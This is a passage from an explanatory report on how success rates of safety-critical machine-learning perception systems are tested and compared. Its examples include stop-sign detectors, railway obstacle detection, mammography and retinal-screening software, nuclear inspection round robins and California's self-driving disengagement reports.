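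Hawkins's example deals with this last problem by testing the stop-sign detector at increasing levels of artificial haze. The chosen model met its performance target up to a level of 0.5. The authority would still need to know what 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

Other testers look for the cases that a detector gets wrong. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added difficult images to existing test sets for stop signs and railway tracks, and measured performance fell on both. They wanted this result because it showed that the new images exposed weaknesses. As with Hawkins's extra images of extreme conditions, the lower score doesn't measure the success rate in actual use.

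### From frames to signs

Suppose the car needs at least 3 detections in 10 frames before it stops for a sign. If each frame succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the car misses the sign only when it gets 0, 1 or 2 detections. The chance of this is

0.05¹⁰ + (10 × 0.95 × 0.05⁹) + (45 × 0.95² × 0.05⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 1.6 signs in a billion.

Now suppose that branches hide 5% of the signs so well that the detector misses them in all 10 frames, but it finds every other sign in every frame. Its success rate per frame is still 95%, but the car misses 5% of the signs, about 31 million times as many as when frames fail independently. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and even a few badly hidden signs can account for nearly all the misses. If the detector fails in every frame for 1% of the signs and succeeds independently in 96% of frames for the rest, the success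 rate per frame is again 95% and the car misses 1% of the signs.

Failures are likely to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a dark coat or a parked van in the way. In the paper's example, a tracking program starts with a 99.9% probability that an object exists, and the detector misses 5% of the time. After three misses in a row, that probability falls to 11% if the program assumes independent failures, but only to 87.5% if it allows for failures that persist from frame to frame. Assuming independence can therefore cause a vehicle to lose track of a real pedestrian, as well as making its safety figures look too good.

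*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 5% of frames, 14 in a row would practically never happen, but a reflection that blinds the camera for a second might cause them. A more useful success rate for the stop-sign detector would be the share of signs it detected in at least 3 of the 10 frames that mattered. A tester can count this from recordings of whole approaches, without assuming anything about independence.

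*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a fuller example, from aviation, of how to connect frames with system safety. It derives requirements for a camera function that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots remain the main safeguard, the safety analysis classes a faulty warning as minor and allows one in 1,000 flight hours. After this allowance is divided among the possible causes, the detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

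The system examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if at least 6 contain a detection. If frames fail independently, a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image meets the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave some margin. At 10%, with independent failures, the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000. If all 12 frames always failed together, it would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

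Pai acknowledges that consecutive images aren't independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, which a tester must then verify on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable as long as the tester checks the limit on missed signs as well as the 10% per-image requirement, because a detector could meet the per-image requirement and still miss far more signs than the limit allows.

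### What mean average precision can hide

Hawkins combines the three requirements for the stop-sign detector into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right. Recall is the share of real signs that it finds, or 1 minus the miss rate. As the detector's confidence threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of that area over all object classes.

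A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds 90% of signs. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10% at any threshold.
- Detector B can find every sign, but one in ten of its reports is false whatever the threshold.

Detectors A and B both have an average precision of 0.90. Detector A misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. Detector B can meet that requirement, but its false alarms might make the car brake for no reason. Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements, but gives no such calculation. It would be simpler to report the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the position error at the threshold the car will use.

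Averaging over classes can conceal a very low score on one class. A detector that scores 0.92 on each of 42 classes of sign and 0.06 on stop signs has a mean score of 0.90 across the 43 classes. Hawkins avoids this by applying the target to stop signs alone, but a developer may quote the mean for all classes in a brochure.

*Synthetica* (2024), on training robots with artificial images, questions whether average precision suits machines that act on what they detect. The score rests on the idea that one more correct detection is worth a few extra false ones. That may be true of an image search, but a robot that reaches for an object that isn't there may break something. *EPSM* (2025) adds that the usual scores ignore an object's type and speed, so missing a parked car counts as much as missing a cyclist crossing the road.

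Researchers have proposed scores that take such dangers into account. *LSM* (2024) tests one for detecting lane markings. In one case, precision was about 100% but the safety score was 0, because the car was moving fast enough that it could have harmed pedestrians or cyclists. In another, precision and recall were close to 0 and the safety score was 0.95. A safety score can therefore differ sharply from measures of accuracy, but designing one also requires judgments. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) averages an accuracy score and a precision score on the grounds that they are equally important. An authority that disagrees would need to see the two scores separately.

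### How many cases a claim needs

The 3/n rule used earlier for labels is an approximation. If a detector handles n independent cases without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 29 successes in 29 trials, the bound is 9.8%, so the test supports a claim of at least 90% detection. The clean record doesn't support a claim of 100%. A single failure raises the number of cases considerably:

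| Success rate supported with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.99% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance. If they plan 29 cases, see a failure and then keep testing until the result looks good, the detector gets extra chances to pass.

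Small tests are also hard on good detectors. One with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, although it comfortably exceeds 90%. Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing a sample size that limits both kinds of mistake:

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developer expects. a and b depend on how often the tester is willing to reject a good system and accept a bad one, and both are 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of each error. For a limit of 5% and an expected rate of 2.5%, the tester needs about 606 cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an expected rate of half that, the tester needs about 315,000, ten times as many as under the clean-record rule.

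All these numbers refer to independent cases, so a tester who wants 29 trials should find 29 signs at different places. For Pai's runway function, verifying the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a miss. Pai also calculates that measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, would take 26,393 independent images. The formula holds for any distribution of errors, so this figure is pessimistic. The ordinary normal approximation gives about 6,800 images.

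When failures are measured per kilometre, the tester counts distance instead of cases. If the limit for unnecessary braking is less than once in a million kilometres, the tester needs about three million kilometres without an instance to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing such distances, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

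### From a miss rate to a hazard rate

A missed object doesn't always lead to an accident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models the chance of a serious accident over a journey, with separate failure rates for perception and for the software that decides how to drive. In some runs, the driving software fails at a rate of 0.001 after a perception failure and 0.000001 after a correct detection. At those rates, missed and correctly detected objects contribute equally to the accident risk when perception fails once in 1,000 times. Below that miss rate, improving the detector helps less than improving the driving software. These failure rates are assumptions, and an authority would want evidence for them.

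In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) give a complete calculation for a freight train with no staff on board, on ordinary open track. The dangerous failure is a report that the track is clear when an obstacle is on it. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one such failure in ten million hours. This corresponds to the second-strictest of the four railway safety levels, and they justify it by arguing that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

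Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 3,400 years for one train. The Bremen study therefore builds it up from the error rates of the parts:

1. A channel consists of a camera and an image-recognition program. The study assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that neither neural networks nor conventional programs would get below 2%.
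2. A module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it fails only when both miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. The train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day. With one module, the hazard rate is 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 1,000 times the limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own inputs but would also be far too high.
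4. The complete system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. All three must therefore miss the obstacle: 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 290 times better than the limit.

This design causes more false alarms. If each of the six channels independently reported an obstacle on one in 1,000 clear stretches of track, the train would brake on about six in 1,000.

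The result depends far more on the channels' independence than on the quality of the detectors. If each channel missed 10% of obstacles instead of 4%, the calculated hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the limit. But if one obstacle in 800,000 were invisible to all six channels, for example a dark tree trunk on a moonless night, those obstacles alone would bring the hazard rate to the limit. If one in 1,000 were invisible to all six, the rate would be more than 800 times the limit.

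Gleirscher and colleagues give several reasons to expect independence. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. Fog and snow affect every camera at once, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. They also propose a statistical test that identifies which pixels each program relied on and checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network.

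This test is helpful, but it isn't enough to support the calculation. Two programs might rely on different pixels and still both miss the tree trunk because it offers too little contrast for either. Ordinary statistical tests would also need an enormous number of obstacles to rule out a shared failure as rare as one in 800,000, and Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs tended to fail together. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, so the researchers turn to UL 4600, which allows a safety case to include errors from imperfect learning.

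The study covers only trains running at up to 120 km/h, because the researchers found no reliable published failure rates for camera-based obstacle detection at higher speeds. In a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues judge that a trustworthy safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains on open track was not yet feasible. They say that existing detectors work reliably enough only up to 120 km/h, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has published the figures. A manufacturer may have good unpublished results at 160 km/h, but an outside analyst can't use them in the calculation until the manufacturer releases them, along with the distances and conditions in which it measured them.

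## What makes two success rates comparable

Suppose the developer of the road-sign detector, with its 96%, reads in a rival's brochure that the rival's detector succeeds 97% of the time. The rival may have the better detector. It may also have tested on easier roads, or counted a sign as found if a single frame out of a hundred produced a detection. The gap between the two figures means little unless the tests match in seven respects:

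| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Task | One detector finds stop signs, and the other also has to read speed limits |
| Unit | One tester counts frames, and the other counts signs |
| Operating domain | One company tested in Arizona, and the other in Scotland |
| Case mix | Both tests include fog, but one has five times as much |
| Reference answers | One labelling team marked half-hidden signs, and the other left them out |
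| Rule for setting thresholds | One developer aimed for few misses, and the other for few false alarms |
| Novelty of the data | One detector trained on pictures of the streets in the test |

The confidence thresholds don't have to be equal, because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in two programs. A fair rule might require each developer to set its threshold so that the detector raises a false alarm in one of every 100 frames that contain no sign.

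An analyst can correct some mismatches after testing. For example, if the rival releases its frame-by-frame records, anyone can recount the results by sign instead of by frame. But if one detector was trained on the test images, the comparison requires a new test on images that neither detector was trained on.

### How the case mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A detects 98% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog, while system B detects 97% and 75%. A is better in both conditions. A's developer tests it with half the signs in fog, and B's developer uses only one-tenth:

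A: (0.5 × 98%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 89%

B: (0.9 × 97%) + (0.1 × 75%) = 94.8%

A buyer who compared the two totals would choose B, which leads by nearly six points. On B's mix, A would have scored 96.2%, and on A's mix, B would have scored 86%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Developers can solve this problem by publishing a separate score for each condition. An authority can then weight the scores by how often each condition occurs in the operating domain, as Wiesbrock did with cats and dogs. If B's developer publishes only the 94.8%, nobody outside the company can make this correction. The ranking can also depend on the operating domain. If A were better in clear weather and B in fog, A could be the better choice for a desert city but the worse one for a foggy coast.

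### Reference answers, thresholds and equipment

Breast screening shows how much a success rate depends on the reference answers. Medical studies report sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom a test finds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography program had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial program with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 NHS mammograms. The readers had a sensitivity of 87.5%.

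One group of British readers was probably not twice as good as the other. The researchers who tested Google's program followed the women for 39 months, so their reference answers could include cancers found long after the mammogram, some of them probably invisible at the time. Taib and colleagues used images from a scheme that tests readers on cases with known answers. A vendor could make its own figure look better or worse by choosing which group's figure to compare it with.

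Taib and colleagues also show why the threshold rule matters. The same program on the same images was either level with the readers or ahead of them, depending on the threshold. At the developer's own threshold, its sensitivity was 88.7% against the readers' 87.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. At a threshold that gave it the same specificity as the readers, its sensitivity rose to 92.1%. The unit mattered too, because scoring whole breasts instead of individual tumours meant the program could get credit for flagging a breast with cancer even if it marked the wrong spot.

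In a 2020 study of 8,805 Swedish women, published in JAMA Oncology, Salim and colleagues compared three commercial programs by setting each to the first radiologists' specificity of 96.6%. One program found 81.9% of the cancers, and the other two found 67.4% and 67.0%. Because the specificity was fixed, no program could find more cancers by raising more false alarms.

The same software can score differently on different equipment. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers ten Norwegian centres that used machines from four manufacturers. The score was the probability that the program rates a random examination with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. It ranged from 0.895 on GE machines to 0.927 on Siemens machines, though differences between the centres' patients may explain part of the gap. Most studies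 of such programs use one site and one type of machine, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Two vendors' published figures may therefore differ because the vendors worked with different hospitals.

### Testing both systems on the same cases

All seven mismatches are easier to avoid if one tester runs both systems on the same cases. Suppose the tester shows A and B the same 10,000 signs and gets these results:

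| | B detects the sign | B misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A detects the sign | 9,540 | 160 |
| A misses the sign | 100 | 200 |

A misses 300 of the 10,000 signs and B misses 360, so their success rates are 97.0% and 96.4%. The two systems get the same result on 9,740 signs, and those signs don't help decide which system is better. If the tester removed the 200 signs that both miss, both success rates would rise, but A would still be 60 signs ahead.

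McNemar's test compares the systems using only the 260 signs on which they disagreed. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and B would miss about 130 of these signs, with a standard deviation of √260 / 2 ≈ 8.1. B actually missed 160, which is 3.7 standard deviations above 130. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 5,000 tests.

If A and B had scored the same 97.0% and 96.4% on separate sets of 10,000 signs, the evidence would be weaker, because one set might happen to contain more hard signs. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 57 tests. Measuring the difference as precisely as the paired test did would take about 24,600 signs for each system. Both calculations assume that each sign is at a different place.

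Engineers can also learn from individual cases where results differ. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports a British pilot in which the software and the human readers recalled different cancers. Two systems with equal success rates may fail on different cases, and an authority might reasonably prefer the one whose misses are less dangerous.

Cases that both systems miss do not affect which ranks higher, but they can reveal a weakness of the whole industry. The Radiological Society of North America assessed 1,537 algorithms in a public mammography competition. None of the ten best flagged a 69-year-old woman for recall, although her invasive cancer was six millimetres across and visible in both views of the breast.

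Paired tests are harder to arrange for cars than for hospital images, because each company designs its detector for its own camera. If the tester feeds both detectors the same recordings, the company whose camera made them has an advantage. The tester could instead mount both cameras on one car and drive a route once. This compares complete systems, which is closer to what an authority certifies, but it can't show whether the software or the camera made the difference.

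### Non-inferiority

A developer often needs to show only that its function isn't meaningfully worse than a comparator. Suppose it tests its detector and an established one on the same 200 signs. Its detector misses eight signs that the established one catches, and the established one misses four that the developer's catches. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so the developer reports "no significant difference" and calls the detectors equivalent.

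The test was too small to show whether the two success rates are equal or the new detector is seriously worse. The new detector's measured shortfall is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points better to 5.4 points worse. If finding no significant difference were enough to establish equality, developers would have a reason to test on as few signs as possible.

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive:

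1. Before the test, the developer and the authority agree on a margin, which is the largest shortfall they will accept as harmless.
2. The tester runs both systems and calculates a confidence interval for the shortfall.
3. The new system passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

The detector above fails with a margin of one point because the interval reaches 5.4. In a test on 20,000 signs, the new detector might miss 500 that the established one detects, and the established one might miss 400 that the new one detects. The shortfall is then half a point, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The new detector is almost certainly worse, but it passes because the authority had agreed that a shortfall below one point does no harm.

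The result of a non-inferiority test depends heavily on the margin. The evaluation of Google's program used a margin of 5%. The program's specificity of 94.3% counted as non-inferior to the first reader's 95.2%, a difference of about nine extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. If the 5% refers to percentage points, the margin would have allowed nearly 50 extra false alarms. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) counted a sensitivity of 87.5% as non-inferior to 88.8%, a difference of 13 more missed cases per 1,000 cancers.

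A margin of five percentage points would make little sense for a stop-sign detector. If the comparator missed 1% of signs, a detector that missed nearly 6% could pass. The authority should base the margin on how many extra missed signs the safety analysis allows. In the British pilot, the researchers recommended determining the acceptable difference between software and human readers.

Repeated comparisons can also lower the standard. If each new detector is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last approved one, the fifth could be five points worse than the original. Comparing every new detector with the original prevents this.

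Rare failures make large samples less informative than they look. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a non-inferiority study in Stockholm that compared combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. Screening detected breast cancer in only 269 of them, so any comparison of how many cancers each combination found depends on those cases.

### Where comparison figures come from

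A developer can rarely get a copy of a competitor's software, so it usually has to rely on figures from other sources. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

| Source | Main strength | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' claims | Often the only figures for the current product | The vendor chooses the test, the threshold and what to release |
| Published papers | Readers can examine the method | Good results are more likely to appear, and vendors' staff often take part |
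| Public benchmarks | Everyone uses the same cases and scoring | Developers tune to the test or train on it |
| Rebuilt competitor systems | Both systems face the same new cases | The copy may be worse than the real product |
| Blinded trials by a third party | An outsider controls the cases, answers and scoring | Vendors with weak products can stay away |

A vendor's reported success rate may be accurate but come from the best of several tests. The buyer seldom learns how many tests the vendor ran or which images it left out.

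Papers at least describe the test, and a vendor's involvement doesn't make one worthless. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019), Eyenuk staff helped test their company's product on images from 101,710 consecutive patient visits. Using consecutive visits prevents a company from picking easy patients. Selective publication is harder to detect, because readers can't see unpublished results. Suppose 20 companies each test a detector on 500 signs, every detector has a true success rate of 95%, and only the five companies with the best results publish. Their published rates would average about 96.2%. A newcomer that reported 95% for an equally good detector would then appear to be below the industry standard.

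Public benchmarks fix the case mix and the reference answers, but a good score may not carry over to ordinary use. IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases* reports that its sensitivity was 96.8% on Messidor-2, a public collection. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% in its main trial, which had 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Part of the drop may come from a different threshold, since the false-alarm rate also fell, from 13% to 9.3%.

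A benchmark may also leave out the products that matter to a buyer. After the RSNA competition, its researchers were still comparing the best entries with commercial programs, according to AuntMinnie's *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*.

A developer can also rebuild a competitor's system from its published description, then test the copy and its own system on the same new images. This allows a paired test, but the developer may spend six months tuning its own detector and a week on the copy. The competitor may also have kept its best ideas out of the paper. The comparison is more convincing if an independent reviewer builds the copy, or if the copy first reproduces the competitor's published score on the original test.

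The order is only a guide. A blinded trial with 50 easy cases would be weaker evidence than a large, well-labelled benchmark.

### Two trials of retinal screening software

In 2021, Grzybowski and Brona counted only two published comparisons of competing programs for diabetic eye screening (*Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*). The same year, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues published a much larger one, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, using images from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

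The researchers invited 23 companies, and five submitted a total of seven programs. Each company sent a workstation with locked software, which the researchers ran offline and erased at the end. No company had used the images before, but all could learn the camera type and image format in advance and adjust their software, so unfamiliar equipment was less of a disadvantage. The programs examined 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, including images that human graders had found unreadable.

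The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% when measured against the VA's original grades, and their specificity ranged from 60.4% to 83.7%. The VA refers patients with even mild retinopathy, whereas many health systems wait until it is moderate, so the task may have been harder than the one some programs were built for. Lee and colleagues suggest that published figures also tend to be higher because many researchers exclude poor-quality images or patients with other eye diseases, and because some programs are trained on a narrow group of patients and do worse on others.

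The original grades can be wrong, so three specialists regraded images from 735 visits without seeing those grades, and another specialist settled their disagreements. Measured against the new grades, the original human graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one program, called G, was not significantly worse than the graders on either measure, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 81.3%. The researchers describe its performance as similar to the graders', but they report no non-inferiority margin, so the trial shows only that they didn't detect a difference. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals also look too narrow, because they extend about 1.4 points either side of each sensitivity. That is one standard error for 735 visits, and a 95% interval needs about two.

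Program A gave the most worrying result. Among patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, it missed 25.6%, while the human graders missed none. The published figures are consistent with 11 misses among 43 patients. All 11 disagreements went against the program, so the paired test gave a clear result from very few patients. If two graders were equally good, the chance that all 11 disagreements would go the same way is 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about one in 1,000.

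When the same programs flagged a patient, they were right 42% to 63% of the time in Seattle, depending on the program, but only 25% to 39% of the time in Atlanta. About 30% of the Seattle visits counted as needing referral, against 15% in Atlanta, so even random flags would have been right more often in Seattle. Most of the difference in referral rates came from unreadable images, which also led to referral. Atlanta had far fewer of them, probably because its staff routinely widened patients' pupils and retook poor photographs.

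*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which tested eight programs on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London, and names the products. The vendors never saw the human grades. The researchers counted a patient as needing referral if the final human grade showed moderate or worse retinopathy, or damage to the central part of the retina.

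| Program | Patients needing referral whom it flagged | The same, if unreadable images also need referral | Patients with proliferative disease whom it flagged | Patients not needing referral whom it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 95.8% | 25.5% |
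| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

NEC ranks first in the first column, half a point ahead of EyeArt, but its false-alarm rate is 30 points higher. Counting unreadable images as referrals puts EyeArt ahead of NEC and Retmarker ahead of MONA. Retmarker is last in the first column but beats OphtAI, MONA, Remidio and Eyecheckup on proliferative disease. About three-quarters of the patients who needed referral had mild retinopathy with damage to the centre of the retina, so those cases largely determined the results in the first column.

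Some comparisons are more reliable. EyeArt found more referable disease than Eyecheckup and raised fewer false alarms, so it ranks higher however the two measures are weighted. OphtAI also beat DRISTi on both measures.

The figures in the last column partly reflect a mismatch between tasks. The programs flagged any sign of retinopathy, while the reference answers separated patients who needed referral from those who didn't. Correctly detecting mild disease could therefore count as a false alarm. But the mismatch doesn't fully explain the figures, since NEC also flagged 61.4% of the patients with no retinopathy, while MONA flagged only 4.3%.

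Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with human graders favours the humans. A second grader checked every image in which the first had found disease, but only 10% of those in which the first had found none. If the first grader missed disease in the other 90%, that mistake became the reference answer, and a program that correctly detected the disease was marked wrong.

Only five of the 23 companies invited to the American trial took part, and only eight of 25 in the English one. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both, but neither trial has results for them. A company may stay out for reasons unrelated to the quality of its product, such as a lack of time or of interest in that market. But the *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) to the English study lists, among the reasons for withdrawal, a lack of confidence that the program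 would perform well on the data. Results across the whole market could therefore be worse than those in the trials.

Lee and colleagues hid the companies' names to encourage them to take part, so a hospital can't use the trial to choose a product. The English researchers published the names and still attracted a slightly larger share of the companies, although they asked later and gave companies 15 months to submit. An authority can make participation a condition of certification, which is a stronger option than either.

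### Seven programs for chest X-rays

A comparison of lung-cancer software produced even wider differences. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software for Lung Cancer Detection* that Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial programs on chest X-rays from the same 5,235 patients. Seventy-two of the patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray. The least sensitive program found the cancer in 15 of these patients (20.8%), and the most sensitive found it in 56 (77.8%). Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%.

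With only 72 cancers at one hospital, chance could explain a gap of a few points between two programs, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 41 patients. All seven programs had European approval, so a buyer could not have learned of these differences from the approval mark. The programs also often disagreed about the same patient. The researchers did not name one best program for every purpose, because a hospital that sends flagged patients straight to a CT scan needs high specificity, while one that uses the software to help radiologists notice more cancers may prefer high sensitivity.

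### Round robins in nuclear inspection

The nuclear industry was already running comparisons of this kind in the early 1980s, with teams of human inspectors. In a "round robin", organisers send the same test pieces to one inspection team after another. An early round robin, PISC I, suggested that the standard ultrasonic procedures of the time performed rather poorly. But some of the defects overlapped and the organisers couldn't separate them, so they ran a second round robin, which Crutzen (1987) describes in *The major results of the PISC II Round Robin test*.

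Fifty teams from 15 countries inspected four heavy steel assemblies containing 120 defects over two and a half years. The organisers then cut the assemblies open to check the defects directly, so the reference answers didn't depend on any inspector's judgment. Eye screening and road-sign labelling can't provide reference answers of this kind.

The detection rate depended strongly on the reporting level, which is the percentage of a reference echo that an echo must exceed before inspectors report it. This level works like a detector's threshold. When inspectors lowered it from 50% to 20%, they found more defects and correctly rejected more of the dangerous ones. They would also get many more reports from steel that its makers had accepted under the 50% rule. Two teams with identical equipment could have very different detection rates if they used different reporting levels.

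The type of defect also mattered. Smooth cracks with sharp edges, such as those caused by metal fatigue, were the hardest to find, while pores and trapped slag were easier. The blocks that inspectors used to set up their equipment contained the easier defects. Crutzen warned that a procedure tuned on those blocks would not reliably detect a fatigue crack, so a supplier's success rate on them would not measure how well it finds fatigue cracks.

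Some teams combined standard and advanced techniques and got almost perfect results, but most of these teams needed several weeks and highly qualified scientists to process the data. A plant operator with a few days and an ordinary crew shouldn't expect the same success rate. In Crutzen's view, some of the results depended too much on the people who had developed the techniques. Most of the defects were also artificial, and the teams generally worked in laboratories, without the access problems of a real plant.

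In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and organisations from five other countries set up PARENT, a programme that tested ways of finding cracks in nickel-alloy welds and separated open tests from blind ones. In the open tests, the teams knew where the flaws were. The NRC explains that the researchers therefore calculated no detection rates from these tests and analysed only how accurately the teams had measured the flaws. For the same reason, a vendor that tests its product on defects it already knows about should be reluctant to quote a detection rate.

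Even well-run trials are hard to compare. Researchers held three large round robins on cracks in stainless steel between 1981 and 1990, and a report for the NRC focuses on the statistical methods needed to get comparable figures from them.

### The ranking of self-driving companies in California

The best-known comparison that met almost none of these conditions came from California. The state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how many miles they had driven and how many "disengagements" they had, which were the times the car gave up control or the safety driver took over. Journalists divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Waymo averaged 5,596 miles per disengagement from December 2016 to November 2017, while Cruise averaged 1,214. These figures made Waymo's cars look almost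 five times as reliable as Cruise's.

The companies may not have counted the same events. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, the state's definition covered detected failures of the technology and cases where safe operation required the driver to take over. Each company decided for itself whether safety had required a takeover. MacDailyNews (2020) quotes Chris Urmson, a founder of the self-driving company Aurora, as writing that the figures "mean little" without a clear definition. A cautious company that told its drivers to intervene early would also report more disengagements than a reckless one with the same car.

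Waymo and Cruise also drove on different roads. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that Cruise tested almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is complex. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a freeway. It will average about 6,900 miles per disengagement if it drives 90% of its miles on freeways, but only about 1,100 if it drives 90% in the city. That gap, for the same car, is larger than the one between Waymo and Cruise.

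Some gaps were too wide for this explanation alone to account for. In 2016, Waymo drove 635,868 miles with 124 disengagements, or about one every 5,100 miles. The figures in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* imply that the other eight companies together averaged fewer than 14 miles per disengagement. Waymo's technology was very probably more mature than most of theirs, though nobody could say by how much.

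Other gaps were too small to be meaningful. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first for 2020, with 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520. Waymo had 21 disengagements that year and Cruise had 27. Two more disengagements for Waymo would have put Cruise first.

Crash counts gave different results but had the same weakness. In the 2016–17 period, Cruise drove 26% of the miles and was involved in 21 of the 27 crashes, so its crash rate per mile was about ten times that of the other companies combined. In two months, it reported more crashes than disengagements. These figures could mean that its cars were more dangerous, that San Francisco is a harder place to drive, or that its drivers seldom intervened.

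The companies themselves criticised the reports. One chief executive called them "woefully inadequate" as a sign of readiness for commercial use, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*. The companies had an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, was just as critical. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he points out that a company could improve its ranking by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing in another state.

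People kept using the ranking because they had little else, and Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology at the time. California could have let readers correct for part of the case mix by requiring separate figures for city streets and freeways. The definition of a takeover would have been harder to fix, because each company's own drivers decided when to take over. To compare the cars fairly, an outside tester would have had to run them on the same routes, with safety drivers who all followed the same rules for intervening.

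## What a favourable comparison proves about safety

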